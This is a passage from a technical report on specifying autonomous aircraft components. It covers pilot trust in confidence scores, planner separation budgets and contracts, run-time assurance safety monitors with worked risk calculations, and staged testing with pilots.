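Taylor also uses Okamura and Yamada's definition of overtrust, which depends on decisions in the same way as the handover threshold. A pilot overtrusts the autonomy if they think it is better at the task than they are when it is worse. Suppose the pilot would succeed 95 per cent of the time and the autonomy 90 per cent. A pilot who believes the autonomy's figure is 97 per cent overtrusts it. One who believes it is 93 per cent is also wrong, but will still take over, so the mistake does no harm. Okamura and Yamada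 advise showing a cue only when trust needs correcting.

### When a correct score still misleads

Pilots can misread calibrated probabilities in aviation weather forecasts. Twin and Turbine, a magazine for owner-pilots, described in 2011 how a US icing forecast had changed from an uncalibrated scale to true probabilities. Forecasters are less sure where ice will be in 12 hours than in two, so the probabilities are usually lower in longer-range forecasts. A pilot who compares the maps may think the ice is clearing. The 12-hour forecast also rarely exceeds 45 per cent, so a pilot who cancels only above 60 per cent would almost never cancel because of it, however dangerous the weather.

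A confidence score can also describe the wrong event. A detector may report 99 per cent confidence that a glider is there, but the pilot needs to know whether the turn behind it will succeed. Similarly, the automation's 75 per cent chance of winning a dogfight is a reason for the pilot to take over only if the pilot's own chance is higher, and the display does not show the pilot's chance.

The requirement should also state how far ahead the score has to be calibrated. If the pilot needs 8 seconds to notice a warning and take over, a score that falls below 98 per cent only 5 seconds before the pilot must be in control is correct but too late. A score can also change too often. Taylor reports that the dogfighting autonomy revised its assessment several times a second, so the display has to smooth the changes enough for a person to follow them. Smoothing adds a delay, which the project has to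 subtract from the warning time.

Looking at the score also takes attention. In the experiment by Vogl and colleagues at USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, aviators understood and anticipated the situation better without the display of the automation's state and reasons. They did best when the display was plain and they decided when to hand over a task. A confidence score is simpler than a display of state and reasons, but it might also make the situation harder to follow.

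Asking pilots whether they trust the score will not reliably reveal these problems. In another USAARL study, 17 military aviators worked with automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable, and the trust they reported was not enough to predict how much they used it. Testers should instead compare needless and missed takeovers with and without the score. They also need simulator reruns to check the score's calibration, because once pilots take over whenever the score is low, nobody sees how those manoeuvres would have ended without the takeover.

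## Specifying the planner's envelope

When perception of a glider is uncertain, the planner can keep the aircraft further away from it. The specification has to state how far, and what the planner may do to get there. These limits define the planner's envelope, the set of states and manoeuvres it may choose from. Many of the limits depend on errors in other components, so the planner's team cannot set them alone.

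### What the envelope contains

The envelope starts with the aircraft's limits, such as its minimum speed and maximum load. It also includes a distance to keep from other traffic, a list of manoeuvres the planner may choose from, and a limit on how much a plan may change after the pilot has seen it.

The planner's envelope is usually much smaller than the aircraft's. At 70 metres per second, an aircraft banked at 60 degrees turns with a radius of about 290 metres. If the planner is limited to 30 degrees of bank, its tightest turn has a radius of about 870 metres. Flight control needs some of this reserve to correct for gusts, and the safety monitor needs the rest for a last-moment escape.

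Permitted manoeuvres also depend on conditions. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) breaks down the steps US Navy pilots take and specifies when an aircraft may act autonomously. For a helicopter choosing where to land, one rule excludes any site whose elevation or wind is out of limits. In the flight tests Costello analysed, an autonomous system completed its task under controlled conditions but failed in unanticipated situations where a pilot would have used judgement. An envelope is no substitute for that judgement, but it can keep the planner out of conditions its designers did not consider.

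The specification also needs a limit that keeps the aircraft's motion predictable. If the estimated speed of the glider fluctuates, the planner may keep switching between passing in front and passing behind. Each plan may be safe, but the pilot cannot tell what the aircraft will do. The specification could require the aircraft to stay within 50 metres of the path it displayed ten seconds earlier, unless keeping its distance from traffic requires a larger change. Once the planner has chosen to pass behind, it should switch only if that path becomes unsafe.

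A planner can follow its displayed path exactly and still surprise the pilot. Testers can check for this by pausing a simulator and asking pilots to mark where they expect the aircraft to be in ten seconds. Familiar manoeuvres should help. Test pilots trusted Auto GCAS partly because its pull-up was the one they had learned to fly.

### A separation budget

Suppose the aircraft must never come within 150 metres of another aircraft. The planner has imperfect information, and flight control doesn't follow the planned path exactly, so the planner has to aim for a larger distance. This invented budget assumes the two aircraft are closing at 50 metres per second.

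| Allowance | Distance | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Required minimum | 150 m | System-level requirement |
| Position error | 20 m | Perception |
| Latency | 15 m | 0.3 s of delay at 50 m/s |
| Tracking error | 25 m | Flight control |
| Other aircraft's turn | 25 m | A 5 g turn for one second: ½ × 49 × 1² |
| Planner must keep | 235 m | |

The teams can trade these allowances against each other. Cutting the latency by 0.1 seconds saves 5 metres of closing distance. If the latency is part of the one second allowed for the other aircraft's turn, the cut saves almost 5 metres of that allowance too, because the distance grows with the square of the time. Together, these savings are about as large as those from halving the position error. As with Auto GCAS, a constant delay needs a smaller allowance than a variable one. If the data have accurate time stamps, the planner can project the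 other aircraft forward and recover most of the 15 metres.

Identifying the other aircraft also helps. A glider banked at 45 degrees moves only about 5 metres sideways in the first second of its turn, so the planner could allow for 5 metres instead of 25. But if the detector mistakes a fighter for a glider, the planner loses 20 metres of margin.

Adding up the worst cases assumes that they all happen at once. Engineers can instead take the square root of the sum of the squares if the errors are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, and if each error has the same small chance of exceeding its limit. Position and tracking error might meet these conditions. Their combined allowance would then be √(20² + 25²), or 32 metres, instead of 45, and the planner could keep 222 metres instead of 235.

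Treating all four allowances this way would give 193 metres, which is too low because the delay always acts in the same direction and the other pilot's turn is a decision, not a random error. Even position and tracking errors may have a common cause, such as a gust that shakes the camera and pushes the aircraft off its path. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, their combined allowance is 39 metres. The bell curve is also least reliable for very rare, large errors, which matter most when a collision is possible.

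### Contracts between components

The 235-metre figure is valid only while perception and flight control stay within their allowances. Engineers can record such dependencies as assume-guarantee contracts, which specify what a component delivers provided that its inputs meet stated conditions. For the glider manoeuvre, they might read:

- **Perception** assumes visibility above five kilometres and a roll rate below 15 degrees per second. It guarantees the other aircraft's position to within 20 metres, at most 0.3 seconds late.
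- **The planner** assumes that guarantee, and that the other aircraft turns at no more than 5 g. It guarantees a path that stays 235 metres from traffic and needs a roll rate below 15 degrees per second.
- **Flight control** assumes planned banks of at most 30 degrees and limited gusts. It guarantees to stay within 25 metres of the path without exceeding the planned roll rate.

The contracts compose if every assumption is either another component's guarantee or part of the operational design domain. Here perception depends on the planner's roll rate, and the planner depends on perception's positions. They can depend on each other without circular reasoning if each guarantee depends only on what has happened so far, because the system can then start in a safe state and stay safe from one step to the next.

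*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine contracts supported by different kinds of evidence. In its example, a car brakes for the vehicle ahead using the median of three distance estimates. The radar's maker guarantees that its error stays within a limit if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does the same if there is no rain or snow. The learned camera system has no guarantee. When both conditions hold, two of the three estimates are within the error limit, so the median must be too, however wrong the camera is. Engineers can therefore prove the perception contract for those conditions and use their tests for the remaining ones. In two case studies, this approach gave stronger probabilistic guarantees than testing the whole system with the same computing budget.

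*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) also gives a method for using contracts to work out what a missing component must do. The new component may assume whatever the system assumes, plus its neighbours' guarantees. It must deliver the system's guarantee and keep its neighbours' assumptions true. The paper applies this method to the controller of a simulated warehouse robot that must stay at least 0.40 metres from a worker crossing its route.

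The separation budget starts with the required 0.40 metres and adds 0.30 for perception error and 0.04 for two small tolerances. It then adds the distance the robot and the worker can cover before the next command, which is 0.90 metres with the oldest permitted data and the robot at full speed. In that case, the reported distance must be at least 1.64 metres, about four times the original requirement. Halving the maximum age of the data would save 0.40 metres, while eliminating perception error would save 0.30.

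Damera and colleagues tested 384 controller designs against the derived requirement and against one that described only the mission and assumed perfect neighbours. Twelve designs met the derived requirement, and all of them were safe when the neighbours performed as badly as their contracts allow. Of the 112 designs that met the mission-only requirement, 88 were unsafe under those conditions. One unsafe design passed all 30 ordinary simulated runs, but broke the limit in 6 of 22 runs under conditions chosen to expose it and came within 0.14 metres of the worker.

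The assumptions behind neighbouring components also mattered. The software that locates the robot is accurate at rest only if the robot turned slowly before stopping. A controller that turned too fast passed the mission-only test, then signalled that the robot had docked when it was still 0.26 metres from the dock. An aircraft planner's envelope may therefore need a limit on roll rate to keep the camera image steady enough for the detector, even if neither the aircraft's strength nor the pilot's comfort requires that limit.

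These results come from simulation, and some of the contracts' limits are only a little above the largest value the researchers observed. A worker who moved faster than any in their recordings could break the assumptions.

### Working back from the controller to perception

Engineers who already have a controller can work out which perception errors it tolerates. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) for an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre line. Its neural network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

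The analysis leaves out the camera and the network and allows the estimates to take any value. The simplest version divides both the aircraft's position on the taxiway and its heading into left, centre and right, and the controller can steer left, steer right or go straight. The analysis first checks that the system is safe with perfect estimates, then works backwards from the unsafe states to find every sequence of estimates that could lead to them. All other sequences are acceptable. The result is the weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft safe, so it requires no more of the network than necessary.

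They then converted this into requirements for single images. For example, when the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, it must steer left. The network may report that it is on the right and pointing straight, or in the centre and pointing right, because the controller steers left in both cases. An error of 10 metres can therefore be acceptable, while an error of a few centimetres and a fraction of a degree can send the aircraft off the taxiway if it crosses two boundaries. At the error rates in the paper's appendix, the network identifies this state exactly only 31 per cent of the time but meets the requirement 74 per cent of the time. Although 74 per cent is still much too low, the rate of meeting the requirement is a better measure of the danger than accuracy.

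The assumption can also serve as a monitor that stops the aircraft when the estimates violate it. The probability of a stop approaches 100 per cent as the run gets longer, and with the same error rates it is already about 8 per cent by the second steering decision. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, but its seven states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the model can reach, so in effect it tracks the position from past steering commands. This works only because the modelled aircraft responds to each command in one way, which a real aircraft on a wet taxiway would not.

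In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), the same group estimated the system's risk by replacing the camera and network with error rates measured on 11,108 images. The network chose the correct heading out of three in 70 per cent of images overall, 96 per cent when the aircraft pointed left and 52 per cent when it pointed right. A check that rejected 18 per cent of images raised the overall figure to 76 per cent and made the modelled aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway. But the model draws a new random error at each step, so it may understate the risk if the network repeats its mistakes.

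Other studies of TaxiNet also found that the danger depends on where the errors occur. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), the network caused additional failures mainly near the runway's edges. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports that the size of the network's error did not reliably indicate system failure, probably because the planner could correct for some errors.

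None of these methods proves that the network meets its contract. Miao and colleagues describe earlier work that learned perception contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, then used them to prove that the vehicle was safe. Testing was still needed to check whether perception met the contracts.

### Contracts for single manoeuvres

A contract can cover one manoeuvre instead of one component. Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs*, propose this for drones that people direct by voice, gesture or buttons. The drone treats "go forward" as a request to move at most one metre, and the contract has three parts:

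- **Before the move:** the drone has understood the request with enough confidence, knows its own position and has recent data on terrain and nearby drones.
- **During the move:** it keeps its minimum distance from terrain and other drones, and stays within a speed limit and a small workspace.
- **After the move:** it has reached an approved position or has stopped safely in a hover.

If the full move would be unsafe, the drone either flies a shorter, safe distance along the same line or refuses the move. It never substitutes a different direction, so its motion stays predictable. Directions are also relative to the operator, whom the drone faces, so "right" always means the operator's right.

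The workspace is a sphere with an example radius of 5 metres, but its centre moves with every command, so it does not limit how far an operator can send the drone in a series of one-metre steps. Only the checks on terrain, traffic and any fenced-off areas do that. Nelson and colleagues have tested an early prototype with a simple simulated drone, and their model does not yet account for wind, position drift or communication delays. A contract for passing behind a glider would have to account for all three, and it could not end in a hover.

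### Assumptions about other people

The 5 g turn in the separation budget is an assumption about another pilot, whom no contract binds. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for automated cars, makes such assumptions explicit. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published it in 2017. For a car following another, RSS sets this minimum distance:

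d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the response time. The formula assumes that the car behind accelerates at up to *a* during the response time and then brakes at no less than *b*, while the car in front brakes at no more than *B*. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The distance is 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 metres. If the car behind commits to braking at 8 instead of 4, it needs only 19 metres, but its braking will be much less comfortable.

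The required distance also depends heavily on how quickly the car in front can stop. If engineers assume that it brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the distance falls to 60 metres, which is too short if it brakes at 8 m/s². If it hits a stationary truck and stops instantly, the car behind needs 135 metres. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a collision and that no collisions happen if everyone follows its rules, but it cannot guarantee safety when others behave outside its assumptions.

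### When the envelope is too cautious

A planner can stay within every limit and still lead pilots to take over. Suppose the approach runs between two gliders 450 metres apart. The aircraft could pass 225 metres from each, which is well over the required 150, but the planner must keep 235 metres away, so it turns away. A pilot who can see both gliders may take over and fly between them. If turning away was safe, this counts as a needless takeover, and the trust requirement limits those to 5 per cent. The planner could have flown between the gliders if it only had to keep the 222 metres from the statistical calculation.

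Hidden margins make this worse. If perception's measured error is 15 metres, its team may promise 20 to be safe, and the planner's team may then round 235 up to 250. Each decision looks prudent, but together they add 20 metres of separation that nobody decided on. Contracts should therefore list measured errors and added margins separately.

The warehouse robot shows that a derived requirement can be too strict. The mission-only requirement accepted 24 designs that were safe under worst-case conditions. The derived requirement accepted only 12 designs in total, so it must have rejected at least 12 safe ones. It also did not clearly keep the robot further from the worker. The closest approach was 1.42 metres for the design tested under the derived requirement and 1.57 metres for one chosen under the mission-only requirement.

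Neither this study nor the TaxiNet studies included a person who could take over, so they do not show how often excessive caution causes takeovers. The closest evidence is that pilots switched off early ground collision systems because of needless warnings. Pilots may tolerate an early turn away from traffic better than an early 5 g pull-up, but a project would have to measure that.

It could adapt the flight test that set the 1.5-second limit for Auto GCAS, using simulated traffic instead of terrain. The result would give the envelope an outer limit as well as an inner one. In the example, a planner that aims for 235 metres may pass at about 305 metres if position error, tracking error and the other aircraft's turn all increase the distance. If pilots find anything beyond 280 metres excessive, the teams have to reduce the errors, because moving the planner's target closer would violate the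 150-metre minimum.

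## Specifying the safety monitor

A planner that contains a learned component may leave its envelope in ways that nobody found in testing. The safety monitor detects this and hands control to a simpler function while there is still time to recover. To specify the monitor, engineers need to decide what fraction of dangerous plans it must detect, how quickly it must detect them, and how often it may intervene needlessly.

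### An unverified planner with a verified fallback

The usual design is run-time assurance. In the glider example, it would work like this:

1. The planner, which nobody has fully verified, proposes a path behind the glider.
2. The monitor checks whether the aircraft could still escape if it followed that path a moment longer.
3. If it could, a switch passes the planner's commands to flight control.
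4. If it could not, the switch selects a recovery function, such as a fixed turn away from the glider. The turn delays the landing but is simple enough to verify.
5. Once the planner's output is acceptable again, the monitor may return control to it.

This design comes from the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complex to verify and a slow one that is proven correct. The system runs the fast program, checks whether its output is sorted, and uses the slow program if the output is wrong or late, so the result is correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

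Flight control is harder, because the monitor often can't check whether a command is correct. It can only check that the command leaves the aircraft in a state from which the simple controller can recover. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one with 747 control laws that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can stabilise it.

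A monitor that only checks whether the aircraft has broken a limit will act too late. Hobbs and colleagues describe two aircraft in formation that must stay 30 metres apart. Just outside that distance they satisfy the limit, but they may be closing too fast for any turn to keep them 30 metres apart. How early the monitor must act therefore depends on the recovery manoeuvre, as with the Auto GCAS pull-up.

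### What the ASTM standard requires

The main aviation standard for this design is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), published by the standards organisation ASTM. This edition, F3269-21, is current and replaced the 2017 edition. The standard was written for uncrewed aircraft, but it says that parts may apply to crewed ones. It also allows a person to act as the recovery function.

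The standard sets two limits. The outer limit, called the predefined bounds, must never be broken. The inner limit is the trigger threshold, at which the monitor activates the recovery function. For the glider, the outer limit might be the required minimum of 150 metres, with the threshold set at a greater distance. The system has worked if the aircraft crosses the threshold but not the outer limit.

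The design also needs coverage, meaning that in every condition where the planner operates, some monitor can detect the danger and some recovery function can deal with it. For example, if the fixed turn needs 300 metres of height, engineers must either provide another recovery function for use below that height or keep the planner switched off there.

The standard requires ("shall") designers to account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. It only recommends ("should") that they choose a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent rapid switching between the planner and the recovery function. A project could therefore comply with the standard and still deliver a monitor that pilots switch off. The system specification should make the false-alarm limit mandatory.

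### From the risk budget to a detection rate

Engineers can derive the monitor's requirements from the probability of harm they accept in each manoeuvre:

harm = u × [(1 − d) + d × r] + (1 − u) × f × h

- **u** is the probability that the planner produces an unsafe plan.
- **d** is the share of unsafe plans that the monitor detects in time.
- **r** is the share of those detections in which the recovery fails.
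- **f** is the share of safe plans that the monitor interrupts.
- **h** is the probability that such an interruption causes harm.

The formula assumes that an unsafe plan always causes harm unless the recovery succeeds. In an invented example, u is 0.001, d is 0.99, r is 0.01, f is 0.01 and h is 0.0001. Unsafe plans then contribute 0.001 × (0.01 + 0.0099), or 19.9 in a million, and false activations contribute about 1 in a million. The total is about 21 in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million without a monitor.

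Suppose the risk budget allows only 1 in 100,000. Better detection alone can't meet that limit, because failed recoveries would use up the whole budget even if the monitor detected every unsafe plan. With the other figures unchanged, the formula gives these requirements.

| Recoveries that fail | Lowest detection rate that meets the budget |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 0.5% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% |

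The monitor's team therefore can't set the required detection rate until the recovery team has a failure rate for the recovery system. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor detects more than 99.2 per cent of unsafe plans, testers would then need to run it on 373 unsafe plans without a miss. At one unsafe plan per 1,000 manoeuvres, they will have to create most of these plans in a simulator.

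A pilot is a much weaker recovery function. The trust requirement in the earlier example lets pilots miss 10 per cent of necessary takeovers. With r at 0.1 instead of 0.01, the original total rises about fivefold, to 11 in 100,000. This matters because, as *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) explains, current safety assurance relies on automated functions handing over to a human.

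### Latency and false activations

A detection that comes too late counts as a miss, so d already includes a time limit. In the earlier example, the aircraft and the glider close at 70 metres per second and the avoiding turn takes 12 seconds, so the turn must start at least 840 metres away. Suppose the sensor data are 0.3 seconds old, the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to confirm the danger and the switch takes another 0.2. These delays add 49 metres, so the danger must be detectable at 889 metres. If a pilot has to make the turn, the 8 seconds needed to notice and take over add another 560 metres. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* likewise requires alerts to give test pilots enough time to abort a manoeuvre.

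A more sophisticated monitor may be too slow. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis may cause the collision it should prevent. It reports only about one check per second for monitors that reason about the meaning of a scene. In one second, the aircraft and the glider close by 70 metres. Some simpler monitors respond within a tenth of a second, in which the two close by 7 metres.

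The false-activation rate also has to be converted, because f applies to a whole manoeuvre while many monitors decide in every frame. A one-minute manoeuvre at ten frames per second has 600 frames. If one frame in 1,000 gives a false alarm and a single alarm triggers the recovery, 45 per cent of manoeuvres will have a false activation. Requiring three alarms in a row reduces this to less than one in a million if the errors are independent, but delays the recovery by 0.2 seconds, or 14 metres of travel. False alarms can cluster just as misses do, so the specification should limit false activations per manoeuvre and let the monitor's team choose how many alarms in a row to require.

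### Faults that the monitor shares with the planner

The risk calculation assumes that the monitor detects 99 per cent of unsafe plans, whatever caused them. If half of them instead came from a sensor fault that also stopped the monitor from detecting them, the total risk would rise to 51 in 100,000, about 24 times the original figure. Even if only 2 per cent of unsafe plans had such a cause, the risk would nearly double.

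In the glider example, the most likely shared fault is that the learned detector misses the glider. The planner then classifies the path as clear, and so does a monitor that uses the same traffic list. F3269 requires checks on the data that reach the monitor, such as whether values are in range and consistent with other measurements. These checks can catch a frozen sensor, but a traffic list that omits the glider may pass them.

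Running a second copy of the same software does not protect against a fault in that software, as the loss of Ariane 5 showed. According to *GURU* (2026), the main concern about common-cause failures in nuclear plants' digital controls is a software fault shared by identical copies, and the established defence is to use different designs. *GURU* also notes that uncertainty estimates get worse when the data differ from the training data, which is when an independent check matters most. A monitor that relies on the detector's own confidence score may therefore fail along with the detector.

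If the monitor has a separate sensor that works in 90 per cent of the cases where the first one fails, the total falls from 51 to 6.5 in 100,000. That is still about three times the original figure.

A separate sensor can also increase false activations. Under the planner's separation budget, the monitor has to act when the predicted distance falls to 210 metres. This is the 150-metre minimum plus 20 for position error, 15 for latency and 25 for the other aircraft's turn. The planner aims for 235 metres and flight control may stray by 25, so the distance in an ordinary pass can fall to 210. If the monitor uses the planner's position data, it only just avoids a false activation. With a separate sensor of the same accuracy, the two positions can differ by 40 metres, so the monitor may calculate 170 metres and take over needlessly. To rule this out, the planner would have to aim for 275 metres.

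Even with separate sensors, the monitor and the recovery function may rely on the same model of the aircraft. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that Simplex may not work after a physical failure, because the failure can change how the system responds. For example, if ice on the wings makes the avoiding turn take 15 seconds, a monitor that assumes 12 will trigger it too late.

### Why most activations may be needless

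With the original figures, a pilot who supervises 1,000 manoeuvres will experience about 11 activations, of which ten are needless. The share of activations that are justified is:

u × d / [u × d + (1 − u) × f] = 0.00099 / 0.01098 = 9%

For half of the monitor's activations to be justified, engineers would have to cut the false-activation rate from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 safe manoeuvres without a false activation.

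A better planner makes this problem worse. If u falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 and f stays at 1 per cent, only 1 per cent of activations are justified. Developers therefore have to tighten the limit on false activations whenever they improve the planner.

The risk budget alone would not justify such a strict limit. False activations cause only about 5 per cent of the harm in the example, and f could rise to 10 per cent before they added another 1 in 100,000 to the risk. But pilots may respond to false activations by switching the monitor off. If they do so in one manoeuvre in 50, the risk nearly doubles, because those manoeuvres are unprotected.

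The evidence from pilots supports a strict limit on false activations but doesn't provide a number. Needless warnings led pilots to switch off early ground collision systems. If early accuracy anchors trust, as it did in Scielzo and Lin's experiment, false activations in a pilot's first few flights may do lasting damage to trust. But that experiment and the icing study by Sarter and colleagues varied the accuracy of advice and did not test a system that takes control. A project would have to vary the false-activation rate in a simulator to find out what rate pilots tolerate.

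### Monitoring inputs, outputs or the vehicle

F3269 allows a monitor to watch the planner's output, the behaviour of the whole aircraft, or both. For learned components, researchers have also developed monitors that check the input.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares runtime monitors for software that finds the runway in images during landing. Some monitors check whether the aircraft is within its specified operating conditions, and others check whether an image differs from the training data. Both kinds can raise an alarm before the software makes a mistake, but neither measures whether it is about to make one. Because the software may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one, raising an alarm for every unfamiliar image would add false alarms and still miss some failures.

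The remaining monitors in their scheme check for abnormal behaviour in the component itself, using its output or internal state. For example, an object that disappears between two frames suggests an error. Dario and colleagues explain that ordinary safety rules are hard to apply here because engineers can't easily write a rule about the values inside a neural network, and for a vision task there may be no other source to compare the network's answer with.

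*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested output monitors on a driving model that writes out its reasoning along with its planned path. The monitors raise an alarm when the path does not match the reasoning. Among nine unsafe plans and 91 safe ones, versions without lane information flagged five or six of the unsafe plans and 28 to 44 of the safe ones. Versions with lane information flagged more of the unsafe plans and 18 to 38 of the safe ones. Safety monitors that ignored the reasoning flagged at most four unsafe plans.

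Even 18 false alarms in 91 plans is a rate of 20 per cent. If only one plan in 1,000 were unsafe, as in the worked example, only about one alarm in 200 would be justified, even if the monitor caught every unsafe plan. These monitors also can't reliably detect an unsafe plan that matches the model's reasoning. If the model misses the glider, it may conclude from what it has detected that the way is clear and fly straight at the glider.

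A monitor of the vehicle's state compares height, speed and position with limits. Like Auto GCAS, it can catch an unsafe plan whatever the cause, if it can measure the danger. But it may act later than an input monitor because it responds only when the vehicle is close to a limit.

The methods can be combined. In a report for the UK's defence research laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide the monitor into guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. In the glider example, an environment guard could disable the planner in thick haze, while a behaviour guard monitors the distance to traffic. But false activations add up. If three guards each interrupt a different 0.1 per cent of safe manoeuvres, the total is 0.3 per cent and only a quarter of activations are justified.

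### Monitors tested in closed loop

Recent tests have let monitors act on the vehicle. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a monitor supervised a human pilot in a modified F-16 through 14 test scenarios on five flights. It kept the aircraft within every limit set on altitude, g-force and position, even when the pilot tried to break them.

The monitor repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. The state is safe if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a known safe condition, such as level flight. As the aircraft nears the edge of the safe region, the monitor gradually blends the pilot's command with the backup command. A requirement for this design would therefore need to limit how much the monitor may alter a safe command, as well as count activations.

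The fourteen successes are encouraging, but even if the trials had been random, they would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent. The flights also did not test a monitor that depends on learned perception, because the aircraft can measure its altitude, g-force and position directly.

*Dual Stress* (2026) found that a vehicle braking when its monitor raised an alarm could avoid a collision in 82 of 85 cases. Because each case starts from an alarm, this result measures r rather than d in the risk formula. With the measured r of 3.5 per cent, the total in the example would more than double, to 4.6 in 100,000. The paper acknowledges that it has not yet compared these results with identical braking at times without an alarm, or diagnosed the three failures.

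Tests should also include cases in which nothing is wrong. Miao and colleagues applied their method for correcting learned perception to nine runs that were already safe, and all nine stayed safe. Nine runs are far too few to show that needless corrections rarely cause harm.

Learned monitors can have high false-alarm rates. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tested monitors that use a learned barrier, which is a function trained to mark the edge of the safe region. In one system, 47 per cent of runs raised an alarm although none became unsafe. Errors in the barrier caused the alarms, and retraining it removed them. In another system, 43 per cent of runs became unsafe, and retraining the barrier and the controller together reduced this to 0.04 per cent. In a test with a robot arm, an alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints. This kept the arm safe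 but prevented it from finishing its task, and an aircraft could not respond the same way because it cannot stop in mid-air.

A learned monitor has the same weakness as a learned planner. *EvoEye* (2026) points out that a monitor trained on a fixed set of drives may be unreliable for behaviour that is rare in those drives. It proposes using the current monitor to choose which new scenarios to collect, so that further training addresses the monitor's weaknesses.

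### Whether a monitor allows weaker assurance of the planner

Run-time assurance appeals commercially because it may let a project use a planner it could not otherwise certify. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) makes the strongest version of the claim, which is that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture ensures that this does not affect safety.

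Aviation already accepts a weaker version for conventional software. Aviation standards grade development rigour from level A, the strictest, to level E. Sha describes a flight guidance system certified only to level C that steers an autopilot certified to level A. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet the level that the planner's task would otherwise require. The strict requirements therefore apply to these simpler parts instead of the planner.

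Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, doubt that this transfers easily to learned components. Checking that an output is in range may not show whether it is safe in context. Adding more checks makes the monitor more complex and harder to verify, which undermines the reason for having it.

The strong claim, that safety does not depend on the planner at all, holds if the monitor can measure every relevant danger and the recovery always works. An altitude limit may come close to meeting these conditions. For traffic, the monitor misses some dangers (d is below 1) and the recovery sometimes fails (r is above 0), so the risk still depends on how often the planner produces an unsafe plan.

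In the worked example, the monitor and the recovery function reduce harm from unsafe plans about 50-fold, so the project can accept about 50 times as many unsafe plans as it could without these safeguards. It still has to show that unsafe plans occur in at most 1 manoeuvre in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 manoeuvres with no unsafe plan. For the most serious failures, commercial aviation's limit is about one per billion flight hours. At one manoeuvre per hour and with the same 50-fold reduction, unsafe plans could occur in no more than 5 in 100 million manoeuvres. Showing that would take about 60 million such manoeuvres, so the monitor does not by itself make the testing practical.

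Hobbs and colleagues describe run-time assurance as a way to increase confidence, not a substitute for having some confidence in the main controller. F3269 advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed controller. Evidence about how the planner was developed can still count, since Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which engineers did not have to treat the complex part as a complete black box.

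Another advertised benefit is that developers can update the planner without verifying the monitor again. This holds if the monitor was verified by a proof that covers every state the planner could reach. But if engineers measured d on the old planner's mistakes, a new planner may make different ones that the monitor is worse at detecting. The new planner may also bring the aircraft closer to the trigger threshold and cause more false activations. Developers should repeat the tests for missed detections and false activations after each planner update, even if the monitor's code has not changed.

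## Testing the assembled aircraft with pilots

Pilots can still take over too often or too late even when the detector, planner and safety monitor all meet their specifications. The trust requirement limits needless takeovers to 5 per cent and missed ones to 10 per cent. These limits apply to the aircraft with its crew, so testers have to measure them with pilots using the whole system. They usually start in simulation, where dangerous situations can't hurt anyone, and give the automation real authority only gradually.

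### From simulation to service

| Stage | What it can show about the takeover limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation without pilots | How often manoeuvres become unsafe, over a very large number of encounters | Anything the simulator models wrongly, and what pilots would do |
| Hardware in the loop | Whether the real computers and controls respond as fast as the simulation assumed | Real weather, real sensor data and pilots |
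| Simulator with pilots | Both takeover rates, including in dangerous encounters | Whether pilots watch as closely on a routine flight |
| Supervised flight | Whether detection ranges, delays and reaction times match the simulator | The rate of missed takeovers, because unsafe manoeuvres are rare and testers avoid causing them |
| Service with limited authority | Both rates for ordinary pilots, after enough flights | Conditions in which the aircraft may not yet fly itself |

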